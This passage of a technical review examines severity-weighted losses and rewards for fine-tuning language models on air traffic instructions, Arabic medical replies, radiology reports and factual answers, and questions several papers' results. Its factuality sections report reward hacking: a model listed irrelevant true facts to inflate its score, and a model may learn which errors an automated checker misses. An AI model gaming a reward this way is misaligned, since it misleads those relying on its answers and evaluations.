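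Chang and colleagues report that changing the constant by several orders of magnitude left the scores the same. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, since a constant of 0.001 would raise the score for a missing condition from 0.10 to 0.25.

AR-Geo agrees with controllers' judgment better than F1, the usual measure. Controllers rated whether 200 model outputs preserved the meaning, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with AR-Geo and 0.44 with F1.

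In another test, controllers chose the safer of two outputs, one with a higher F1 but missing a critical item and the other with that item kept. AR-Geo agreed with their choice in 76 percent of pairs, and F1 agreed in 41 percent. If every pair followed that design, the controllers chose the output missing the critical item 41 percent of the time, so they were far from unanimous about what makes an interpretation safe.

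### Weighted and unweighted training

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 2,035 labeled examples. They also tested models without fine-tuning, using prompts that contained rules and worked examples. In the table, strict recovery is the share of transmissions in which the model got every action and every item right.

| Model and method | F1 | Exact list of actions | Strict recovery | AR-Geo |
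|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, short prompt | 0.308 | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-8B, rules and examples | 0.684 | 0.548 | 0.372 | 0.489 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain cross-entropy | 0.700 | 0.464 | 0.396 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-8B, weighted loss | 0.772 | 0.638 | 0.584 | 0.686 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weighted loss | 0.767 | 0.620 | 0.600 | 0.697 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rules and examples | 0.773 | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.707 |

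The weighted loss improved every measure. Strict recovery rose from 198 transmissions to 292, and the share of headings recovered rose from 20.8 to 67.7 percent. The difference is much larger than in most of the experiments on synonyms and numbers. Even the best fine-tuned model completely recovered only 60 percent of the transmissions.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did about as well as the two weighted models without any fine-tuning. Its AR-Geo of 0.707 is too close to theirs to call it better, because testing on only 500 transmissions leaves an uncertainty of about ±0.04. The longer prompt raised its score from 0.487, a bigger gain than the weighted loss achieved over plain cross-entropy. The same prompt brought Qwen3-8B only to 0.489, so a developer who needs a small model would still have reason to fine-tune it.

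Ordinary fine-tuning raised AR-Geo surprisingly little, by 0.026 over the unmodified Qwen3-8B with a good prompt, and the fine-tuned model was worse at listing the actions. Either cross-entropy is badly suited to this task, or something was wrong with that run.

### Other differences between the runs

The plain model trained for two epochs and the weighted one for three, so the extra training could account for part of the gain.

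The two runs may also have used different limits on the length of a training example. Chang and colleagues write that the weighted model reached its score "when trained with the correct context length", which was 8,192 tokens. The wording suggests that an earlier run used the wrong limit. A limit that is too short can cut off the end of the answer, so the model never learns to write it. They don't confirm the plain run's limit, but the running times suggest that it used the same limit or a similar one. The plain run took about 57 minutes for two epochs, or 28.5 per epoch, and the weighted run took 89 minutes for three, or 29.7 per epoch. Heavy truncation should have made the plain run noticeably faster.

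The saved plain model has "fast" in its name and the weighted one has "v3", so the weighted model may have received more work. If it was the third attempt and the plain model was a quick first try, the comparison is biased toward the weighted model.

Chance is a less likely explanation, although each method had only one run. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) found an apparent benefit from more training data that was statistically significant with one random seed but vanished with three new ones. That benefit was only 10 of 1,000 test items, whereas Chang and colleagues gained 94 of 500 transmissions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that repeated training runs varied about twice as much as the usual error bar for a limited test set would suggest. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 across five seeds on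 one especially unstable task, which is a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. With that much variation, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, about a third of the 18.8-point gap in strict recovery.

A more serious limit is that Chang and colleagues compared the weighted loss with plain cross-entropy on only one base model, with a single run of each. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Qwen3-4B with the weighted loss, and both did well, but they did not train either with plain cross-entropy.

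### Do the weights deserve the credit?

It is unlikely that the model simply labeled more things as critical. Doing so might have raised AR-Geo, strict recovery and heading recall, which mostly measure whether the model found the correct items. But F1, which also counts wrong labels, rose from 0.700 to 0.772. The score for the exact list of actions, where one extra action counts as a failure, rose from 0.464 to 0.638.

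They also count against a pure trade-off, in which the model would do better on altitudes by doing worse on frequencies. F1 calculated with the controllers' weights rose by 0.061, slightly less than unweighted F1 (0.072), so the improvement wasn't concentrated in the items that the controllers considered most important. This eases the concern that low-weight items were neglected, but it is also evidence against the idea that the severity weights caused the improvement. Results for each item would show whether any low-weight items got worse, but Chang and colleagues give them only for headings.

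The loss and AR-Geo use weights from the same survey, but this probably did little to fit the model to the test. Strict recovery doesn't use weights, and it rose more than AR-Geo. Chang and colleagues also recalculated AR-Geo with equal weights for the eight models they had tested with the short prompt, and no score changed by more than 0.02. They did not repeat this for the fine-tuned models. These small changes also mean that the forty controllers' ratings have hardly any influence on the score. AR-Geo drops sharply when any required item is missing, so it mainly measures whether an instruction is complete.

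The gain in headings probably overstates the improvement in safety. The scoring requires the model to split "turn left heading two eight zero" into an action and a heading. Many models kept the whole phrase as an action, which counts as a missed heading even though the number is still there. With the short prompt, Qwen3-8B had kept the number in 69 of 93 cases (74 percent), more than the 67.7 percent of headings it recovered under the strict rule after weighted training. Much of the increase could therefore come from learning where to split the phrase. But headings explain only part of the overall gain. The test set contains about 100 of them, so the model recovered fewer than 50 additional headings, while it got 94 additional transmissions completely right.

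The most plausible explanation for the rest is the format of the answers. The model writes its labels in JSON, which has many brackets, quotation marks and repeated field names. *TAB-PO* (2026) examined two other collections of structured answers and found that only 20 and 13 percent of the tokens carried the content that counts for the score. If the share is 20 percent here and each content token gets five times the weight of a formatting token, the content's share of the total weight rises from 20 to 56 percent. This would happen even if altitude and frequency had equal weights, so the benefit could come from emphasizing content over formatting, with no contribution from severity.

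Testing this would require training one more model, with the same weight on every labeled item and a lower weight on the formatting. If that model also reached 0.686, the controllers' ratings would have added nothing.

### Judging pilots' readbacks

In the second experiment, the model compared an instruction with the pilot's readback and classified the readback as correct, high risk, critical or extreme. A wrong speed is high risk, a wrong altitude is critical, and two or more critical mistakes at once are extreme. The test set has 1,000 artificial examples: 300 correct, 300 high risk, 300 critical and 100 extreme.

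Chang and colleagues give the risk rating a weight of 2.0 and the explanation a weight of 0.5. Their program multiplies these weights by 2.0 for extreme examples, 1.5 for critical, 1.0 for high and 0.7 for correct ones. The risk rating therefore has a weight of 4.0 for an extreme error and 1.4 for a correct readback.

The table shows percentages before fine-tuning, with a short prompt, and after it.

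| Model | Correct risk level, before | Correct risk level, after | Risk rated too low, before | Risk rated too low, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0 | 93.0 | 24.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 90.6 | 15.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.4 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 8.0 |

Accuracy improved greatly after tuning, but Llama rated risks too low more often. Before tuning, it had mostly erred by rating them too high. A model that rated every readback as extreme would never rate a risk too low, so the rate of dangerous underrating is informative only alongside overall accuracy.

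The published figures for underrating are inconsistent. The formula defines the rate as a share of all 1,000 examples, which would mean that Llama gave 80 ratings that were too low, but only 64 of its ratings were wrong. The numbers would fit if the rate were a share of the 700 faulty readbacks. If the formula is right for the two Qwen models, they underrated about 9 and 12 percent of the faulty readbacks, not 6 and 8 percent.

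With either calculation, all three models' remaining wrong ratings were mostly too low. This is odd, because giving more weight to the severe examples should have pushed the models toward ratings that were too high. The weights may have been too small, or their effect may have faded over the five epochs of training, as it did in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

Chang and colleagues also measured how far each rating was from the right one, and nearly all the ratings that were too low missed by a single level. These one-level errors affect the score equally, but their consequences can be very different. The controller still gets a warning if the model rates an extreme error as critical, but gets none if it rates a high-risk error as correct. The second type may be common, because the models still had trouble with readbacks that left out a condition, which is a high-risk error.

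Perfect agreement with the labels would not satisfy every controller, because controllers rated the same error differently. In the survey, 50 percent rated a dropped condition high-risk and 45 percent rated it critical or extreme.

The main results for readbacks include no model fine-tuned with plain cross-entropy, so we can't tell from them whether the weights helped. The large gain in accuracy could come entirely from learning the categories, since each type of error always has the same risk level. Prompting alone also worked fairly well. Given rules and examples, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 87.8 percent of the risk levels right and rated 5.7 percent too low. Deng and colleagues also left their language model unchanged, but added a small trained classifier and retrieved similar examples for each readback. Their system corrected 96.6 percent of faulty readbacks on a different, partly artificial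 dataset.

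## Medicine: severe cases and severe errors

In medicine, "severity" can describe a patient's condition or a mistake. A patient who writes to a doctor about crushing chest pain is a severe case, but many words in a good reply could change without putting the patient at risk. A question about a headache is a mild case, but a reply that gives ten times the right dose of a painkiller could kill the patient. An objective that gives more weight to severe cases therefore doesn't necessarily give more weight to severe errors.

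### Weighting by the patient's condition

Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi (2026), in *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation*, fine-tuned ten small language models on 32,000 Arabic questions from patients and the replies of healthcare professionals. In the air traffic experiment, controllers' ratings determined the weights. Here, a classifier reads the patient's question and estimates the probabilities that the case is non-critical ($p_{nc}$), neutral ($p_n$) or critical ($p_c$). From these, the training program calculates one weight for the whole answer:

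$$w=\alpha\,p_{nc}+\beta\,p_n+\gamma\,p_c,\qquad L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w\,(-\log p_t)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_t$ the model's probability for the correct token. In the "balanced" setting, $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 1.5. The "mild" setting uses 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and the "strong" one 0.25, 1 and 1.75. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, the weight simplifies to

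$$w=1+c\,(p_c-p_{nc})$$

with $c$ equal to 0.25 for mild, 0.5 for balanced and 0.75 for strong.

If the classifier were always certain, the balanced setting would give critical cases three times the weight of non-critical ones. But it is right only about 52 percent of the time, and in the three examples that Alansary and colleagues print, it rates critical and non-critical as almost equally likely. The table shows the weights these examples would get.

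| Patient's question | Non-critical | Critical | Mild | Balanced | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to deal with a lump in the neck | 32% | 36% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| A cheek swollen because of tooth decay | 37% | 28% | 0.978 | 0.955 | 0.933 |
| Whether turmeric raises blood pressure | 35% | 29% | 0.985 | 0.97 | 0.955 |

With balanced weights, the neck lump counts only 7 percent more than the swollen cheek. The answer to the third question is that turmeric helps lower blood pressure. Changing "lower" to "raise" would reverse the advice, but "lower" gets the same weight as the rest of the answer, 0.97. Every filler word in the answer about the neck lump gets a higher weight.

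Like any weight on the context, this one can help only an imperfect model, and it may make that model worse on less critical cases. Checking this would require separate scores for critical and non-critical questions, but Alansary and colleagues report only one overall percentage for each model.

### A gain that the weights can hardly explain

The headline gain of 12.10 points is for AraGPT2-Base, an Arabic model, over its untuned version. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning is 6.43 points. The table shows the percentages for five of the ten models.

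| Model | Untuned | Cross-entropy | Mild | Balanced | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraGPT2-Base | 54.04 | 59.71 | 59.75 | 66.14 | 65.91 |
| AraGPT2-Medium | 59.16 | 60.14 | 60.48 | 67.18 | 60.55 |
| Dialect-ar-gpt-2021 | 60.41 | 60.73 | 62.12 | 67.13 | 60.52 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.83 | 57.96 | 58.68 | 66.86 | 65.15 |
| Bloomz-560M | 63.59 | 63.65 | 63.91 | 65.52 | 63.79 |

Balanced weights scored highest for all ten models and beat cross-entropy by 1.9 to 8.9 points. Alansary and colleagues' explanation is that these weights are the best compromise between attention to risk and general performance.

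The weights seem unlikely to have caused this. AraGPT2-Medium scored about 60.5 with both the mild and the strong weights, but 67.2 with the balanced weights, which lie exactly halfway between them. If the weights caused the difference, a weight of 1.02 for the neck lump question would help a great deal, while 1.01 and 1.03 would do almost nothing. Some of the other 32,000 questions probably have more extreme weights, but a peak this narrow suggests that the balanced runs differed in some other way, such as the length of training.

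*A Severity-Based Curriculum Learning Strategy for Arabic Medical Text Generation* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, gives another reason for doubt. Its experiments used plain cross-entropy and changed only the order of the data, starting with mild cases, then mild and moderate ones, then all cases. AraGPT2-Base reached 63.21 percent, and LFM2-700M reached 68.00 percent, higher than any model trained with the weighted loss.

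If each stage made the same number of passes through its data, the models saw each mild case three times as often as each critical one. The scores therefore rose both when critical cases counted slightly more and when they probably counted much less, although the models saw them last. Extra training explains this better than severity does.

The two papers also don't name the metric behind their percentages. A third paper by the same team, *Severity-Aware Curriculum Learning with Multi-Model Response Selection for Medical Text Generation* (2026), uses BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in two texts. It reports a score of 72.51 percent for the untuned AraGPT2-Base, not 54.04, so the earlier figures come from a different metric or a different setup.

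BERTScore would be a weak test of medical advice in any case. In *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), it had a correlation of 0.802 with human labels of 100 short Arabic medical answers, while a language model acting as judge had a correlation of 0.978. In the third paper, Alansary and colleagues leave tests for hallucinations, harmful advice and safety in emergencies to future work, so their results don't show that weighting severe cases prevents severe errors.

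### Rewards for matching a radiologist's findings

Work on radiology comes closer to weighting the errors themselves. A model writes a report on a chest X-ray, and a program compares it with the radiologist's report on the same image. The content of these reports is fairly standard, so the program can break both into findings and check which agree.

*Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) bases its reward on RadGraph, a collection of reports in which radiologists marked body parts and observations. A model trained on RadGraph labels each observation as present, absent or uncertain. The simplest version of the reward is the F1 score for these labeled items, comparing the generated report with the radiologist's.

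Suppose the radiologist wrote "small left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax", meaning a little fluid around the left lung and no collapsed lung. If each of the five content words is one item, a report with "tiny" instead of "small" matches four of five and gets a reward of 0.8. A report that claims a pneumothorax changes that item from "absent" to "present", so it also matches four of five and gets 0.8. The reward therefore penalizes the false pneumothorax no more than the synonym.

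The rewards improved the findings even though they did not account for severity. Delbrouck and colleagues first trained a model with cross-entropy and then continued with reinforcement learning. With their best reward, which also checks whether each item has a relation to another, the score for five common conditions rose from 44.8 to 62.2 on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays. A separate score that penalizes contradictions rose from 26.8 to 43.3. These gains are good evidence that the reports became more accurate, because neither score was part of the reward and the model's architecture did not change.

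### Counting errors and grading them

Later metrics separate errors that could change a patient's treatment from those that couldn't. In *ReEvalMed* (2025), for example, describing a mildly enlarged heart as severely enlarged is a significant error, but describing severe enlargement as "moderate-to-severe" is not.

GREEN, a metric that Ostmeier and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to find the significant errors. *Revisiting LLM Adaptation for 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) gives the formula:

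$$\text{GREEN}=\frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings}+\text{significant errors}}$$

This is a threshold, so every significant error counts as 1, whether it would delay a follow-up appointment or kill the patient.

In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) replaced the threshold with grades they developed with heart and lung radiologists. An urgent finding, such as a pneumothorax compressing the heart, has a weight of 1. A finding that changes treatment but isn't urgent, such as a nodule, has a weight of 0.5. A finding that is worth recording but has little effect on care, such as an extra rib in the neck, has a weight of 0.25, and changes that are normal for the patient's age have a weight of 0. The grade depends on the patient, so calcium in the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may have a weight of 0.5 in a 25-year-old.

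If $C$ is the total weight of the correct findings, $E$ that of the invented ones and $W$ that of all findings in the radiologist's report, the score is

$$S=\frac{C-E}{W}$$

Another formula keeps negative scores above −1. Normal findings don't count. The table applies both metrics to an X-ray that shows an urgent pneumothorax, a nodule and an extra rib, assuming GREEN treats only the rib as insignificant.

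| Error in the model's report | GREEN | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Misses the extra rib | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Misses the nodule | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Misses the pneumothorax | 0.67 | 0.43 |

CRIMSON is less convincing on wrong details. It gives a significant mistake about a finding, such as naming the wrong lung, a penalty of 0.5. The credit for a finding of weight $w$ is then $w\cdot w/(w+0.5)$, which is 0.67 for the pneumothorax. A report that puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side would therefore score 0.81, higher than one that misses the nodule, although a doctor who relied on the report might treat the healthy lung.

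Baharoon and colleagues compared the metrics with six radiologists' counts of the clinically significant errors in reports on 50 cases. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Averaged over four sets of reports, tau was 0.74 for GREEN's plain error count, 0.73 for CRIMSON's plain count and 0.78 for CRIMSON's severity-weighted count.

The weights seem to help a little, but this test can't show that the grades are right. The radiologists also counted a missed pneumothorax and a missed nodule as one error each, so the improvement may come mainly from ignoring trivial errors.

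A second test measured how well the metrics judged relative severity. It used 30 cases in which three radiologists had to agree on which of several reports was best. CRIMSON matched their choice in all 30 cases, while GREEN matched it in 10 and in none of the three about clinical significance. The team built these cases to probe the weaknesses it had designed CRIMSON to avoid, so the perfect score probably overstates CRIMSON's advantage. CRIMSON also agreed most closely with the preferences of three radiologists in a broader comparison of 100 pairs of reports.

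### Training on error counts

Several groups have used such metrics as rewards. In *μ²Tokenizer* (2025), a model generated many reports for each CT scan. The researchers scored the reports with GREEN and used preference training to make the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring ones.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, trained a chest X-ray model called UniRG-CXR. After ordinary fine-tuning, they used a reward based on three measures of similarity to the radiologist's report. In a last stage, they added a reward for avoiding clinical errors, which a language model counted:

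$$R_{\text{error}}=\frac{1}{\text{errors}+1}$$

This reward is 1 for a report without errors, 0.5 for one error, 0.33 for two, 0.25 for three and 0.2 for four. Removing the only error in a report therefore raises the reward by 0.5, while removing one of four raises it by 0.05. Fixing a missed pneumothorax in a report with four errors thus raises the reward a tenth as much as fixing the only, possibly harmless, error in another report.

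When Liu and colleagues left this reward out, the number of errors rose and fell during training without lasting improvement, whereas it fell steadily when they included the reward. The same program supplied the reward and counted the errors in this comparison, so some of the decline could come from the model learning which errors the program overlooks.

They also had four radiologists from the United States, Canada and India mark the errors in reports by four models. The table shows the average number per report.

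| Model | Significant false findings | Significant omissions | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 0.292 | 0.875 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.492 | 0.975 | 2.58 |
| MedVersa | 0.433 | 1.183 | 3.11 |
| MedGemma | 0.533 | 1.283 | 3.33 |

Radiologists counted significant errors separately, which most of the studies on translation and air traffic did not do. UniRG-CXR made about 20 percent fewer of these errors than GPT-5 but only 3 percent fewer errors overall.

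The averages are consistent with 120 readings for each model. If so, UniRG-CXR had 35 significant false findings and GPT-5 had 59, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. UniRG-CXR had 105 omissions and GPT-5 had 117, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agreement among the radiologists was moderate, at 0.54. In their main description of the study, Liu and colleagues don't say whether the radiologists knew which model had written each report.

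The comparison also can't show that the reward reduced the errors. The four models differ in size, training data and architecture, and the radiologists did not read reports generated by the version of UniRG-CXR that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. Including that version would have tested the training objective directly.

### Two metrics that disagree

In *CARE-X*, Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026) published scores from before and after reinforcement learning. Their reward for reports combined GREEN, RadGraph and BERTScore. They never used CRIMSON as a reward, so it provides an independent check. The earlier version has no CRIMSON score because they submitted it to a public leaderboard before CRIMSON became available. The table compares their model with MedGemma, a medical model from Google, on four collections of chest X-rays.

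| Collection | GREEN, before | GREEN, after | GREEN, MedGemma | CRIMSON, after | CRIMSON, MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.351 | 0.388 | 0.293 | 0.236 | 0.082 |
| IU-Xray | 0.548 | 0.630 | 0.724 | 0.666 | 0.524 |
| CheXpert Plus | 0.282 | 0.306 | 0.246 | 0.266 | 0.111 |
| ReXGradient | 0.492 | 0.506 | 0.566 | 0.448 | 0.282 |

Training improved the GREEN score in all four collections. Ranjit and colleagues add that CRIMSON confirms a real gain in clinical quality, but showing this would require a CRIMSON score from before reinforcement learning. The finished model scores higher on CRIMSON than its rivals, and it may already have done so before that training.

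On IU-Xray and ReXGradient, GREEN ranks MedGemma higher and CRIMSON ranks CARE-X higher. The severity grades or the treatment of normal findings could explain this difference. If GREEN counts statements like "the heart is normal in size" as matches, a report with nine correct normal statements and a missed pneumothorax scores 9/10. Training on such a score could teach a model to list more normal findings instead of improving its detection of dangerous ones.

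Ranjit and colleagues also trained the model on multiple-choice questions about X-rays, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy rose from 94.9 to 96.5 percent on questions about negation and from 81.9 to 88.3 percent on questions about location. Mistakes of these kinds turn "no pneumothorax" into "pneumothorax" or left into right, so reducing them is valuable even though the reward treats all questions alike. Accuracy fell slightly, from 76.0 to 74.9 percent, on questions about measurements, where an all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for coming close.

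Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, instead adjusted how strongly the reward affects training on each word. One version gives more weight to words that occur in few of the reports the model generated for the same X-ray. This weight measures how informative a word is, so if every report mentions the pneumothorax, the word gets hardly any extra weight, however urgent the finding is. Another version gives more weight to words that help a classifier recognize the diseases in the radiologist's report. It does not target words that describe an invented disease, because that disease is not in the radiologist's report.

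Some researchers let users choose how to weight errors. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, trained a model that lets users adjust the balance between invented and missed findings when it writes a report. An emergency department and a screening program could use the same model, with the emergency department accepting more false alarms. This answers part of Elkan's objection to fixing error weights during training. For evaluation, the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the company Harrison.ai, proposes a metric that penalizes a missed pneumothorax more than a harmless omission, with weights that each hospital can adjust.

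None of these rewards grades errors by the harm they would do. Ranjit and colleagues list severity-weighted rewards among the open problems. CRIMSON could provide such a reward, and Baharoon and colleagues have released a version that runs on a hospital's own computers. But a designer would have to guard against reward hacking, as with any learned metric.

### How Baichuan-M3 weights false claims

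*Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) describes a medical language model whose training includes a penalty for false claims. One program splits each answer into atomic claims, and another searches medical sources and labels every claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. The simplest penalty would be the share of claims without support. But a model can lower that share by adding true and useless statements, so the team merged claims with similar meanings and gave each remaining claim a weight:

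$$R_{\text{fact}}=-\frac{\sum_k w_k I_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

$I_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is refuted or uncertain and 0 if it is supported. The weight $w_k$ is the highest similarity between the claim's embedding and that of any sentence in the answer. The team calls this an evaluation by semantic density and intends it to penalize errors in core diagnostic statements more than errors in marginal ones.

The formula does not do this reliably. Each claim comes from the answer, so it resembles at least the sentence it came from. The match should be almost perfect when the claim fills a whole sentence, and weaker when it shares a long sentence with other claims.

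Suppose an answer says, "Ibuprofen relieves pain. Adults can take 400 mg every six hours with food, but not if they have kidney disease." The similarities in the table are invented but follow this pattern.

| Claim | Weight | Penalty if only this claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen relieves pain | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Adults can take 400 mg every six hours | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| People with kidney disease should not take it | 0.65 | 0.27 |

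Without weights, the penalty would be 0.33 for each claim. The weights would make the penalty smallest for an error in the warning, even though that error could do the most harm. The weight measures how closely a claim resembles a sentence, so it would reflect harm only if writers put dangerous statements in short sentences of their own.

A second mechanism adjusts the penalty to the quality of the answer. The task reward $R_{\text{task}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and depends on a list of criteria, such as whether the answer asks about warning signs. The total reward is

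$$R=R_{\text{task}}+\lambda R_{\text{fact}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{1+e^{-50(R_{\text{task}}-0.85)}}$$

The factor $\lambda$ is below 0.001 for a task reward of 0.70, 0.08 for 0.80, 0.50 for 0.85 and 0.99 for 0.95. False claims in a mediocre answer therefore have almost no effect on the reward, however much harm they could do. The team wanted the model to learn to reason before it faced the full penalty, because strict penalties had made models too cautious.

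The gate can even give a worse answer a higher total. If the weighted share of unsupported claims is 20 percent in two answers, the one with a task reward of 0.95 has a total of 0.75, while the one with a task reward of 0.80 has a total of 0.78. This should be rare, since only about 8 percent of claims lacked support in the version trained without the factual penalty.

The task reward could still account for harm. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10, so a criterion such as "recommends a dangerous dose" could have a large negative weight. This would come closer than the similarity weights do to weighting errors by their consequences, but it would only cover dangers that someone had thought to include as criteria.

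### Fewer false claims, of unknown severity

The penalty reduced false claims. The table compares the finished model with a version trained without the penalty. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations that a language model grades against lists of criteria.

| | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the factual penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| With the factual penalty | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

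Refuted claims fell by almost half, while the HealthBench score dropped by about one point. For this test, the team used a stronger program to extract claims and checked each one with a new search, so the result can't be due to errors in the faster checks used during training.

In a separate ablation, the Baichuan team compared three rewards from the same starting point. With the task reward alone, the HealthBench score reached about 0.68, but the hallucination rate rose to 0.08. Adding the plain share of false claims as a constant penalty reduced hallucinations but sharply lowered the HealthBench score. The full method reduced the hallucination rate to about 0.035 and kept the score near 0.665.

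This shows that the full method is better than a constant penalty, but the two differ in the merging of similar claims, the weights and the gate. The gate is the most likely reason the score held up, because it switches the penalty off while an answer is still weak. The similarity weights may have contributed nothing. Rerunning the full method with every weight set to 1 would show whether they did.

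Doses are a particular weak point. To save time, the training program reuses earlier verdicts for claims with similar embeddings, and the team acknowledges that this can confuse claims that differ slightly in dosage. The team relies on merging and weighting claims to correct the problem. But merging also groups claims with similar embeddings, so the program could put "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" in one group and check only one of them.

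The hallucination rate counts a refuted claim as 1 and an uncertain one as 0.5, regardless of the subject. It therefore can't show whether dangerous claims became rarer at the same rate as harmless ones. The team lists rare, high-risk errors among the remaining problems. For its test of medical interviews, it had already divided 8,857 items of patient information into critical and supplementary ones. Dividing the refuted claims in a similar way would show how many of the eliminated errors could have hurt someone.

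## Rewarding answers for the share of true claims

The false-claim penalty in Baichuan-M3 is a medical version of a type of reward that researchers have mostly developed on biographies and general-knowledge questions. Such rewards usually penalize every false claim equally, whatever harm it could do.

### From an answer to a score

As in Baichuan-M3, one program splits the answer into atomic claims and another checks each claim against retrieved documents. "On Tuesday, nurse Achterberg reduced the dose" becomes three claims: the change took place on Tuesday, Achterberg made it, and it was a reduction. If the documents support $S$ of the $T$ claims, the factual precision is $S/T$. With one mistake in this sentence, the precision is 0.67 whether the mistake is in the day or the direction of the dose change.

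Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) used these counts for preference training in *FLAME*. Their model wrote four answers to each factual question, and a program paired the most precise answer with the least precise one. Before this stage, they fine-tuned the model on its own answers to factual questions, because a pilot study had shown that training on more precise answers could make a model less precise. In that study, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote biographies with a precision of 39.1 percent, or 55.4 percent when it could consult retrieved documents. Fine-tuning the model on the biographies written with documents lowered its precision without them to 35.7 percent, and adding preference training that favored those biographies lowered it to 23.5 percent. The model had probably learned to write about things it did not know.

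In the main experiment, with Llama 2 70B, ordinary preference training for helpfulness raised the number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0. With FLAME, the number was 28.5, and there were slightly more true claims than after ordinary training (25.9 against 24.6). A language model used to judge general helpfulness rated FLAME's answers above the ordinary model's in 51.2 percent of comparisons, so reducing false claims did not seem to make the answers less helpful.

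FactAlign, another method from 2024, labels answers as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing them in pairs, and it also labels individual sentences. An answer counts as desirable if its F1 score is above the model's own average, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026). Here F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target of 100. An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.30 and an F1 of 0.43.

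### A reward that favors length

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned the counts into a reward for reinforcement learning. They first had to make the checking faster, because the standard program, VeriScore, took about two minutes per answer. Their version takes less than five seconds. The reward is

$$R=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu B$$

$B$ is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. In the main version, $\lambda$ is 0 and $\mu$ is 0.1, so the first term usually supplies most of the reward. Amatya and colleagues call the method FactGRPO, after its training algorithm, GRPO, which generates several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

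If 19 of an answer's 20 claims are true, the first term is 19/21 = 0.905, whether the false claim is about someone's middle name or a lethal dose. Correcting the false claim raises the term to 0.952 in both cases.

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also gives longer answers a higher score at the same precision. At 90 percent precision, an answer with 20 claims scores 18/21 = 0.857 and one with 10 claims scores 9/11 = 0.818. Adding a doubtful claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being true is higher than the current $S/(T+1)$. If that value is 0.6, adding a dose that has a 65 percent chance of being right raises the expected score.

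True but irrelevant claims always raise the first term. Suppose a biography has ten claims and five are true, for a score of 5/11 = 0.45. Adding ten correct statements about the person's profession would raise the score to 15/21 = 0.71. This gain of 0.26 is more than twice what the answer could lose by becoming less relevant.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The next table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results, averaged over six test sets, for different combinations of the three terms.

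| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda$ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |

The version with the highest precision gave the least useful answers. Adding the relevance term restored most of the lost usefulness but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The model still made fewer than half as many unsupported claims as before. That would be a large reduction in errors, but Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have people check the answers, and they did not sort the errors by severity.

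### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the count with a binary reward. A language model compares the whole answer, without splitting it into claims, with retrieved documents. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 if the model finds any.

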